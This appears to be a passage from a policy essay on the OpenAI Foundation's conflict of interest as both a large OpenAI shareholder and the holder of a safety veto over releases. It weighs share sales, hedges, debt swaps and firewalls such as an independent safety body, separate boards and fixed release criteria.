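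The separation is incomplete, because conscientious trustees might still count the good done by grants funded with Anthropic's shares. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, Anthropic says that the Fund and the founders' and employees' pledges will together devote roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. A release worth $50 billion to Anthropic would then add about $10 billion to future giving, compared with the $11 billion that the same release added to the OpenAI Foundation's holdings in the earlier example. A trustee who thought a dollar of grants did a dollar's worth of good could tolerate almost as much extra harm as the Foundation's directors would.

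The difference is that the trustees don't spend the money. They get no credit for the cures it pays for, so they have less reason to exaggerate how much good it does. This advantage would shrink if the Fund or the founders gave money to the organizations the trustees run. Anthropic could avoid the problem by making trustees' employers ineligible, though this might deprive a good health charity of a large grant.

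People paid by a fund inside a company may become reluctant to criticize that company. Anthropic gives the effect of AI on jobs as an example of the Fund's work, and had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing it. Economists who hope for some of that money may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses Anthropic. Grants from the OpenAI Foundation could have the same effect, but an independent foundation could at least choose to pay a company's critics, which the company itself will seldom want to do.

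The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also better protected from the company, because the Foundation is a legally separate charity. The Fund's shares belong to a subsidiary of Anthropic, which issued them, so the Fund's assets stay within Anthropic until the Fund gives them away. If Anthropic ran short of cash, its board could use assets meant for the Fund's future grants to pay the company's bills, unless the Fund's terms prevent it.

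## Reducing the exposure: selling, hedging and fixed payments

Anthropic kept its charitable shares away from its trustees. The OpenAI Foundation already has both OpenAI shares and the safety veto, so it would have to make its wealth depend less on OpenAI to reduce its conflict of interest.

The simplest way to reduce the exposure is to sell shares, and some people want the OpenAI Foundation to do so. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, plans to press the Foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble bursts, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. David Manheim argued in *$1 billion is not enough* (2026) that the Foundation should sell shares and give away tens of billions of dollars a year. Both were mainly concerned with the money available for charity, but sales would also reduce the Foundation's incentive to favour OpenAI. In theory, the Foundation could instead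 tie sales to the share price, exchange shares for debt, hedge its stake or surrender its warrant.

### What the Foundation has said about selling

The Foundation has no published policy on selling its shares. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI said the nonprofit could start using its resources "immediately". Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, promised at least $1 billion over the following year but did not mention selling anything. In December 2026 a spokesperson said the Foundation would use its OpenAI shares to support its mission, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). It could do that by selling them, borrowing against them or keeping them for decades.

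The OpenAI Foundation must have raised some cash, because it began 2025 with only about $14 million, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and has since paid out several hundred million dollars in grants. It may have sold a few shares, taken a loan or received money from OpenAI Group, though no sale is publicly known. If its next tax return takes as long to appear as the last one, outsiders won't find out until late 2027.

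The attorneys general seem to have left the Foundation to decide whether to sell ordinary stock. Such sales aren't among the changes that require advance notice under its agreement with the California Attorney General, and they don't appear in Not For Private Gain's point-by-point account of the two states' conditions.

The Foundation's board could probably approve a sale without asking either state, although an attorney general could still go to court, as Pennsylvania's did over Hershey. OpenAI probably has a say too while it is private, because private companies usually restrict who can buy their shares.

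### How much investors could buy

OpenAI's employees sold $1.5 billion worth of shares to investors in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in a sale completed in August 2026, according to Insider.gr. At $7 billion per sale, selling a $200 billion stake would take nearly 29 sales. The Foundation's stock is now probably worth about $275 billion (22% of $1.25 trillion), which would take about 39 sales. Employees would also want to sell, and they might resent a charity that sold its shares ahead of theirs.

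Investors might have bought more OpenAI shares in October 2025 if they could. OpenAI had already raised the limit for each seller from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request, and more than 600 people sold shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. About 75 people sold the full $30 million, together accounting for about a third of the value of all shares sold.

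A stock-market listing would make much larger sales possible. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). The Foundation's stake is worth about three and a half times the roughly $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its public offering in November.

That comparison is a little too encouraging. Of the nearly $120 billion that investors paid in Anthropic's offering and the accompanying private sale, only about $2 billion went to existing shareholders, according to Zinner. The rest went to Anthropic, which can use it to grow. Investors might be less eager to buy from an owner who is selling its stake. Existing owners also usually promise the banks that they won't sell for several months after a listing.

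### Selling on fixed dates

Under a fixed schedule, the Foundation would decide in advance how many shares to sell and when, and preferably let an outside manager carry out the sales, so that buyers wouldn't suspect its directors of selling ahead of bad news.

The table shows what would happen if the Foundation started with 22% of OpenAI and sold 5% or 10% of its remaining shares every year for ten years. The last column uses the earlier example of a release that adds $50 billion to OpenAI's value.

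| Sold each year | Shares left after ten years | Stake in OpenAI | Extra expected harm the Foundation tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 22% | $11 billion |
| 5% of the remainder | 60% | 13.2% | $6.6 billion |
| 10% of the remainder | 35% | 7.7% | $3.8 billion |

These figures exclude dilution and the warrant. Even the faster schedule would take about 23 years to bring the stake down to 2%, where the conflict almost disappears, and the slower one would take about 47. Selling a tenth of the original shares each year would eliminate the stake in ten years.

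The cost to the charity depends on how OpenAI does. Suppose the Foundation puts the proceeds into a diversified portfolio that grows by 7% a year, and ignore its grants. For every $100 it has now, after ten years it would have:

| Sold each year | OpenAI's shares rise 20% a year | They rise 7% a year | They lose 90% over the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $619 | $197 | $10 |
| 5% of the remainder | $520 | $197 | $30 |
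| 10% of the remainder | $446 | $197 | $47 |

The faster schedule would leave the Foundation with 28% less wealth than the slower one if OpenAI did very well, and nearly five times as much if OpenAI did very badly. In the good case, OpenAI shares would still make up 48% of its wealth after ten years of selling, because the shares it kept would have grown faster than its other assets.

Selling would also have some direct costs. Selling 10% of the stake would raise about $27.5 billion in the first year. If buyers demanded a 5% discount, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion, more than it promised to give away in a year. But as a charity, it would generally not owe the tax on gains that is a common reason for other large shareholders to put off selling.

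A foundation selling its shares on a schedule has a short-term interest in their price until the sales end. If it will sell shares next month, it benefits from a high price then, even if the company is hiding a danger that will come out in five years, when the buyers will bear the loss. Frequent small sales would help, since the price on any single date would not matter much.

### Selling when the price rises

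The Foundation could instead sell whenever the price reached certain levels. Suppose it had decided in October 2025 to sell a tenth of its remaining shares each time the price rose by another 25%. The price has somewhat more than doubled since then, so it would have made three sales, totalling about 27% of its shares. A tenfold rise from the October price would trigger ten sales and leave it with about 35% of the shares it started with.

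Directors may find this rule easier to accept, because they would never have to sell after a fall. But if the price never rose, the Foundation would never sell, and its wealth would depend on OpenAI as much as before. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, which is already a warning sign.

Price triggers could also make the conflict of interest worse. If the Foundation had promised a hospital money from its next sale, and the share price was just below the level that would trigger that sale, its directors would have an added reason not to stop a release that week. With fixed dates, the sale would go ahead whatever they decided, though perhaps at a lower price.

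### Debt instead of shares

OpenAI Group could take back the Foundation's shares and promise it fixed payments instead, making the Foundation a lender. The Foundation would then gain almost nothing from OpenAI's growth but would lose its money if the company collapsed, so it would have a financial reason to favor caution.

OpenAI probably can't afford to exchange the Foundation's shares for $275 billion of debt. At 5% interest, the debt would cost nearly $14 billion a year, more than a quarter of the company's annualized revenue, and OpenAI is already losing money. It would have to pay the Foundation with cash from new investors, whose willingness to invest would depend on OpenAI's valuation, so the Foundation might worry about the valuation almost as much as it does now. A smaller exchange, of perhaps a tenth of the shares, is more plausible.

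The charity would give up all future growth on the shares it exchanged. Both boards would have to approve the terms, and since they have mostly the same members, the directors would largely be negotiating with themselves over a very large sum of charitable money. The attorneys general would therefore have good reason to insist on outside advice.

### Hedges that limit gains and losses

A hedge is a second investment that offsets the risk of the first. A common kind is the collar. If a share costs $100, its owner can buy the right to sell it for $80 and cover the cost by selling someone else the right to buy it for $120. Until those rights expire, the share is worth between $80 and $120 to its owner, whatever happens to the price.

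This would probably make the Foundation's problem worse. The table shows the Foundation's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, from the release described earlier, which has a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to OpenAI's value and a 1% chance of making its shares worthless.

| What the Foundation has | The release succeeds | The release ruins OpenAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% of the stock | +11 | −275 | +8.1 |
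| The same stock with a collar | +11 | −55 | +10.3 |
| The same stock, with all gains sold to someone else | 0 | −275 | −2.8 |
| $275 billion of OpenAI debt | 0 | −275 | −2.8 |

A successful release would raise the share price by 4%, well below the collar's cap, so the Foundation would keep the whole gain. But if OpenAI failed, the collar would protect the Foundation from most of the loss. The gamble would therefore be more attractive to the Foundation with the collar than without it.

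The third row is a better hedge for an overseer. The Foundation would sell the right to any gains above today's share price for cash that it would keep whatever happened, but it would still bear all the losses if the price fell. It would then have no financial reason to want growth and a strong reason to fear the company's collapse. This resembles the profit caps that OpenAI abolished in 2025, except that the cap would apply to the charity. Such an overseer might be too strict, but the public would probably mind that less than one that was too lenient.

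Any hedge on this scale would be hard to arrange. A bank that took the other side would normally protect itself by selling borrowed OpenAI shares, which it can't easily do until the company is listed. After a listing, the market would have to absorb the bank's sales instead of the Foundation's. Most hedges also expire within a few years, and the Foundation would have to pay the going price for a new one. OpenAI Group might also have to approve the contract if its rules restrict hedging.

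### Giving up the warrant

The warrant adds at least $2 billion to the $11 billion of extra harm in the earlier example, and it rewards gambles on enormous growth. Giving it up would remove both effects but leave the ordinary stock unchanged.

If the $26.8 billion in the tax return is the warrant's value, giving it up for nothing would benefit OpenAI's other owners by about $21 billion. (The Foundation would get roughly a fifth of the value back, because the warrant would no longer dilute its own shares.) Charity directors could hardly justify that, but they could more easily justify selling the warrant back to OpenAI Group for cash. Swapping it for ordinary shares would remove the warrant's odd reward for gambling but increase the Foundation's stake. Both boards would have to agree to any of these deals, and the warrant's undisclosed terms might affect what is possible.

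Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* says he does not expect OpenAI to honour the warrant, because he thinks the nonprofit has already lost hundreds of billions of dollars in the restructuring. If he is right, the Foundation would lose little by giving up the warrant, and should take any reasonable cash offer for it.

The Foundation could also lose ordinary shares without being paid for them. OpenAI has not said where the shares would come from if it gave the American government 5% of the company. Not For Private Gain warns that they could come from the Foundation. That would cut the Foundation's stake from about 22% to about 17% and reduce its conflict of interest, but it would give away $62.5 billion of stock while OpenAI's other investors gave up nothing.

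### What to buy with the money

The Foundation's choice of new investments matters almost as much as the sale. If it put everything into a fund that held a small stake in nearly every large company in the world, it would have a financial reason to care about damage to companies other than OpenAI. A cyberattack that shut down banks, airlines and hospitals might cost OpenAI very little, but it would hurt many of the fund's companies.

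In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, an owner who held only OpenAI shares would accept a risk of up to about 3.8%. If half of the public's losses fell on companies in the fund, an owner of the fund would accept only about 0.8%. Someone who counted all the losses, but no benefits to customers, would accept about 0.4%. Holding the broad portfolio therefore moves the risk an owner would accept most of the way towards the level the public would accept.

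Selling the stake and spreading the money across the world's listed shares would also shrink the Foundation's gain from a release. If those shares are worth about $150 trillion, $275 billion would buy 0.18% of them, and a release that now earns the Foundation $11 billion would earn it only about $90 million.

The portfolio is still an imperfect stand-in for humanity's interests. An epidemic that killed a million people in very poor countries might barely affect share prices. Because the portfolio covers the whole market, the Foundation would also gain if AI made the economy more productive, so it might favour developing AI quickly. The portfolio would also include the big AI companies, although the Foundation could leave them out.

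Spreading the Foundation's money across several AI companies would solve much less. If it owned Anthropic and Google shares as well as OpenAI's, it would have less reason to rush out a model to take customers from them, which is an improvement. But suppose Congress abandoned a bill that would have made AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and all their shares rose by 10%. The Foundation would gain $27.5 billion, the same as if it had kept all its money in OpenAI.

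### Objections to selling early

The most common objection to selling is that the shares may be worth far more later. In a comment on Manheim's post, Michael Townsend suggested that many grantees would choose $10,000 in six years over $100 today. Manheim replied that if OpenAI grew that fast, the Foundation could give away $20 billion a year and lose only about 13% of its eventual wealth. The loss would actually be about 11% if the Foundation sold at the end of each year and about 25% if it sold at the start, but it would still be very rich either way.

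Manheim also thinks selling early makes sense if the growth never comes, because the Foundation would have sold at today's inflated prices. He argues that if OpenAI builds AI that ends poverty and cures diseases, grants will matter less later than they do now. This argument is less convincing, because powerful AI could also create new dangers, and the Foundation might wish it had saved money to deal with them. Manheim says paying for such work is OpenAI Group's job, but an independent charity could fund research that the company would rather not fund.

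Townsend's choice is attractive mainly because it assumes the growth will happen, but the directors don't know that it will. They could keep some shares in case it does, and they don't have to sell everything this year.

Tobias Häberli, another commenter, doubted that a new foundation could spend so quickly. He noted that Coefficient Giving, an experienced grantmaker, took until 2025 to direct more than $1 billion in a single year. That is a good reason to give money away slowly, but the Foundation could sell shares much faster than it makes grants and invest the unspent proceeds elsewhere.

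A big sale might also look like a loss of confidence in OpenAI. Manheim says this is less likely if the Foundation has a clear reason to sell, such as grants to pay for. He goes too far when he argues that OpenAI must be a bubble if a sale could make its price collapse. Buyers would want a discount on a fifth of almost any company sold all at once. If the Foundation published a schedule of sales years ahead, buyers would have little reason to see each sale as a loss of confidence.

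Investors who clearly believe in OpenAI sell too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define it* that the investment firm, one of OpenAI's main backers, is selling part of its stake. Three months after that report, OpenAI raised money at a much higher valuation than in March.

Mowshowitz raises a more serious concern, that an owner who gives up financial rights tends to lose control rights later. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares, but selling ordinary stock would make it easier for other shareholders to remove the directors it chose. If each ordinary share has one vote on removals, removing a director now takes the votes of about 85% of the other shares. After ten years of selling 10% a year, 72% would be enough. The Foundation could reduce this risk by asking for a stronger veto over removals before it sold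 much of its stock.

Finally, early sales could make private investors rich at the charity's expense. Before OpenAI is listed on a stock exchange, ordinary people mostly can't buy its shares. The buyers in the employees' 2025 sale included the investment firms Thrive and Dragoneer and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025). If the share price later rose tenfold, firms like these would receive gains that the foundation could have spent on medical research.

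Buyers would also take the losses if the price fell, so a sale at a fair price isn't a gift. But a fair price is hard to determine when a few invited firms set it, and when most of the Foundation's directors also run the company that invites them. The Foundation could hold an auction open to pension funds and other charities, or sell only what it needs for grants until the listing and begin larger sales afterwards.

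## Separating safety decisions from the endowment

The OpenAI Foundation would need years to sell enough OpenAI shares to remove the conflict of interest. In the meantime, it could keep its shares but take safety decisions away from the people who manage those shares. A rule or structure that does this is called a firewall.

In 2003 ten Wall Street firms agreed to put firewalls around their research analysts, who had been recommending shares that the firms' bankers were trying to sell. The bankers lost their say over the analysts' pay. A firewall around the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would have to cover the members' pay, who appoints them and who supplies their information. If the endowment's managers control even one of these, they can influence the committee's decisions. For example, members with guaranteed salaries may judge a release too leniently if the endowment's managers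 decide whether to reappoint them.

### What the critics asked for and what they got

A coalition of more than fifty Californian nonprofits wanted the most complete separation. Before OpenAI restructured, the coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to calculate the full value of the OpenAI nonprofit's assets and have OpenAI transfer it to "independent nonprofit entities", according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. Their precedent was Blue Cross of California, a former nonprofit that gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. The campaign group Public Citizen also argued that OpenAI's existing nonprofit shouldn't receive the money, because the company controlled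 that nonprofit.

This plan would have protected the endowment better than it protected the public. A foundation that gets stock when a nonprofit converts, as in the Blue Cross case, can be very independent and still have no power over the company. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, told reporters that he didn't oppose conversions in principle and wanted this one to create an independent entity, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

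Not For Private Gain cared more about control of the company. The table compares the group's demands in *An Open Letter* (2025) and a May follow-up (Not For Private Gain, 2025) with the terms the attorneys general obtained.

| What Not For Private Gain asked for | What the attorneys general obtained |
|---|---|
| A board majority with "no direct or indirect personal interests" in the company | A majority of independent directors on the company's board, which itself judges who is independent |
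| "The staff and budget necessary" to oversee the company | Free use of company staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, with no minimum |
| "Routine and timely updates" on activities that might conflict with the mission | The committee's chair sees what the company's board sees |
| The mission ahead of profit in every decision | The mission alone in safety and security decisions |
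| Management powers for the nonprofit, or enforcement "at least as independent and robust" as the attorneys general then provided | Power to choose the company's directors and to stop releases |
| Oversight of the changes by the attorneys general or an independent body | Regular meetings with the attorneys general, and experts at the Foundation's expense to review certain major changes |

In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". But apart from the mission-only rule, they do nothing to separate the committee's decisions from the endowment. That rule limits what directors may consider, but they can still know how a decision would affect the endowment.

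The terms may still change. In May 2026 the Eyes on OpenAI coalition asked Bonta to evaluate whether the structure guards well enough against conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two of the coalition's members, report in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that his office has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI.

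### Separate boards

One option is for the Foundation and OpenAI Group to have no directors in common. Eyes on OpenAI complained in 2025 that too much overlap between the boards makes it hard to tell whose interests the nonprofit's board is serving, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The attorneys general required only a little separation. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, concluded that the Foundation had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent".

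Separate boards would reduce the bias that comes from affiliation, which the auditing experiments suggest could be large. But the Foundation's board would still own the shares, appoint and pay the committee, and get most of its information from the company. Even a director who had never served on OpenAI's board would have a bigger fund to give away if a release went ahead.

A smaller change would be to separate only the committee, by limiting its membership to Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board. The Foundation has two such directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, so one more would make a committee of three. But the other directors could still replace them.

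### A safety body with its own money

Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told LAist that the committee needs more independence and that he hoped for "a truly independent body". The most independent version would be a separate organization with its own staff, a fixed budget and no OpenAI shares.

The Foundation could easily fund a staff of specialists. Fifty of them at $1 million a year each would cost $50 million a year. If government bonds pay 2% more than inflation, $2.5 billion of them would cover that indefinitely, and the Foundation could buy them by selling roughly 1% of its stock. The budget would then not depend on OpenAI's share price.

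It is harder to decide who should appoint the members. If the Foundation's board chose them, the endowment's managers would control them again. The members could choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, or the attorneys general could choose them from a list drawn up by scientific academies. Involving the attorneys general would bring in politics, but they don't need OpenAI's share price to rise.

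Moving the committee would also break the deal with California, which requires the committee to belong to the Foundation and be chaired by a Foundation director. It might be simpler to leave the committee where it is and move the money. As Aguilar and Bracy point out, the Foundation's control doesn't depend on its ordinary stock. The Foundation could give that stock to a new charity with different directors and keep the Class N shares, the committee and $2.5 billion in bonds. This would create roughly the independent charity the Californian nonprofits asked for while preserving the veto.

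The new charity would also get the stock's voting rights. Because it would want the share price to rise, it might help investors remove a company director they thought too cautious. The Foundation could prevent this by making the gift conditional on a promise never to vote for such a removal.

### Independent managers and blind trusts

A milder reform would put outside managers in charge of the endowment. Politicians sometimes use a similar arrangement called a blind trust, in which a trustee buys and sells investments without telling the owner, so the owner eventually no longer knows which companies to favour.

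If a blind trust held only OpenAI shares, the Foundation's directors would still know what was in it, and after a stock-market listing they could look up the share price. For this reason, American ethics law treats the assets an official puts into a blind trust as known to the official until the trustee disposes of them. The trust would start to work only if its managers sold many of the shares and kept the amount secret, which would be difficult for a charity that has to publish its tax return.

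Independent managers would still be useful after a listing. The committee will often know about dangerous flaws before investors do, and insider-trading law generally forbids selling shares on the basis of such knowledge. Managers who heard nothing from the committee could keep selling on schedule. But this separation mainly protects the buyers of the shares. The Foundation's board would still appoint and pay the committee and benefit from the stock.

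### Recusal

A director with a conflict of interest can leave the room while the others decide. OpenAI's 2019 rule on directors with financial stakes took this approach.

Recusal works well when the conflict is personal and somebody else can do the job. Christiano is also a senior adviser at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. His colleagues at the center can do that work instead.

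Recusal might also help with the kind of complaint that Eyes on OpenAI made in May 2026, when it asked Bonta to investigate alleged conflicts of interest over OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras (The Sacramento Bee, 2026). But all eleven directors share the Foundation's own conflict, so if everyone affected recused themselves, nobody could vote.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Before anyone knows how much a particular release is worth, OpenAI could decide what would make a model too dangerous to release. For example, it could promise not to release any model that completes a simulated attack on a power grid in more than 1% of tests.

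Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to set its safeguards this way. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises a review at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated the framework for 17 months. OpenAI had to improvise the safeguards for Astra.

OpenAI writes these criteria, runs most of the tests and can change the rules. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of the first. OpenAI faces penalties under California's AI safety law if it breaks the newer policy.

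A better rule would let OpenAI tighten its criteria at any time but make it wait six months before loosening them. The delay would keep OpenAI from loosening the criteria just to get a particular model launched. The committee would still have to judge dangers that nobody had foreseen, so it would need to keep its power to stop a model that passed every test.

### Review by an outside authority

The attorneys general can already hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review changes such as a sale of the company, not model releases. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. The agreement sends disputes to a court in San Francisco, but millions of people might already be using the model by the time a judge heard the case.

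Outside experts have recently gained more access to OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

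Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. None of the arrangements he describes lets an assessor stop a release. An outside body would probably need a law giving it that power.

| Design | Who appoints the deciders | Who pays them | Who informs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present committee | Foundation's board, mostly company directors | Foundation | Mainly the company |
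| Separate boards | Foundation's board, still a shareholder | Foundation | Mainly the company |
| Separate safety body | Itself or an outside authority | Its own fixed fund | The company and its own specialists |
| Independent endowment managers | Foundation's board | Foundation | Mainly the company |
| Recusal | Foundation's board | Foundation | Mainly the company |
| Criteria fixed in advance | The company, which writes the criteria | The company | The company's tests |
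| Government approval | Elected officials or their appointees | Taxpayers | The company, under a legal duty |

### A dangerous model two weeks before a listing

Suppose OpenAI plans to list its shares on 15 March and wants to launch a new model before then. On 1 March its testers find that the model could help criminals hack banks and hospitals. Engineers could fix this in three months. Releasing the model now would bring the public $4 billion more in benefits than waiting, but it would also create a 0.1% chance of an attack that costs third parties $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, which exceeds the added benefit, so a disinterested overseer would wait.

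A delay would also cut OpenAI's value at the listing by $50 billion. All but $10 billion of that would come back after the model's release, and the Foundation would bear 22% of the lasting loss, or $2.2 billion. If a dollar of grants does a dollar's worth of good, an overseer who counted the grants would put the benefits of releasing now at $6.2 billion. That is more than the expected harm, so this overseer would release the model now.

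OpenAI had named four members of the committee by October 2025, according to LAist. If they are all still there, Christiano is the fifth, and three of the five also sit on the board of the company that is about to list. Under the mission-only rule, they cannot count the $2.2 billion. But if they put the chance of an attack at 0.07% instead of 0.1%, an estimate nobody could prove wrong, the expected harm falls to $3.5 billion and the release looks justified.

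They would also know that they couldn't delay the model quietly, because OpenAI would probably have to tell investors before selling them shares. Perhaps the most likely result is a compromise, such as launching the model to selected customers so that the listing can go ahead. If Kolter and Christiano insisted on a full delay, the other three could outvote them.

With separate boards, nobody on the committee has spent a year preparing the listing, so its members are less tempted to accept the lower estimate and a delay becomes more likely. But the $2.2 billion still belongs to the Foundation, whose board could replace the committee's members if it disliked their decision.

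A separate entity with no shares would compare $4 billion with $5 billion and order the delay. The Foundation couldn't dismiss the entity's members or cut its budget. If the entity's veto had the same protection as the Class N shares, OpenAI couldn't weaken it before the listing, because California requires 21 days' notice of such changes.

This body might also be too strict. If the expected harm were only $3 billion, releasing the model would be the right decision. But the body's members might still delay it, because they would take much of the blame for an attack and get little credit for a useful product.

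If OpenAI's testers mistakenly called the flaw minor, all three bodies might approve the model. A separate entity would be more likely to catch the error, but only if its own specialists had time to test the model.

### Objections to separation

Separated overseers may know less about the company than directors who attend its meetings, and employees often know things that never reach official reports. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then published an open letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee and others. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

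Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a safety body shouldn't have to rely on employees who volunteer information and may fear for their jobs. It would need the right to question any employee in confidence. Overlapping boards don't solve this problem, because directors also depend largely on what managers tell them.

Another worry is that independent overseers answer to nobody. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. The next year Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted,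 and it later spun off its ice cream businesses, according to Gioino.

A safety body's job would be much narrower than protecting a social mission, so it would have fewer chances to start a political fight. Its members should still serve fixed terms and publish their reasons, and a court should be able to remove them for serious misconduct. Fried prefers overseers whom a large majority of investors can remove, because such overseers will back off from plans that investors strongly dislike. But this would make overseers more accountable to investors, whose financial interest the firewall is supposed to keep out of safety decisions.

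Employees might also refuse to go along with a separate body, as they did with the board in 2023. Their cooperation would be hard to keep if there were a delay just before a listing, though even if the listing went ahead, they would probably have to wait several months to sell their shares. Published criteria would help, because staff could see that the body was applying a rule they already knew.

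### Who would have to agree

The Foundation could make several of these changes on its own, while others need the company, its investors or the attorneys general.

| Change | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|
| End the overlap between the boards | Foundation |
| Limit the committee to Foundation-only directors, with its own staff and lawyers | Foundation |
| Hire independent managers for the endowment | Foundation |
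| Fix release criteria and slow down any loosening | Foundation and company |
| Give the ordinary stock to a new charity | Foundation, probably the company before a listing, and in practice the attorneys general |
| Move the committee into a separate entity | Foundation, company and attorneys general |
| Extend the mission-only rule to lobbying | Foundation, company and probably its shareholders |
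| Require government approval of releases | Legislators |

The Foundation has more power over whether the company consents than the table suggests, because it appoints every director of OpenAI Group. Investors will be harder to persuade after OpenAI goes public, since people who have just bought shares may resent a profit limit that the prospectus didn't mention. If the Foundation wants a stronger firewall, it should build one before then.
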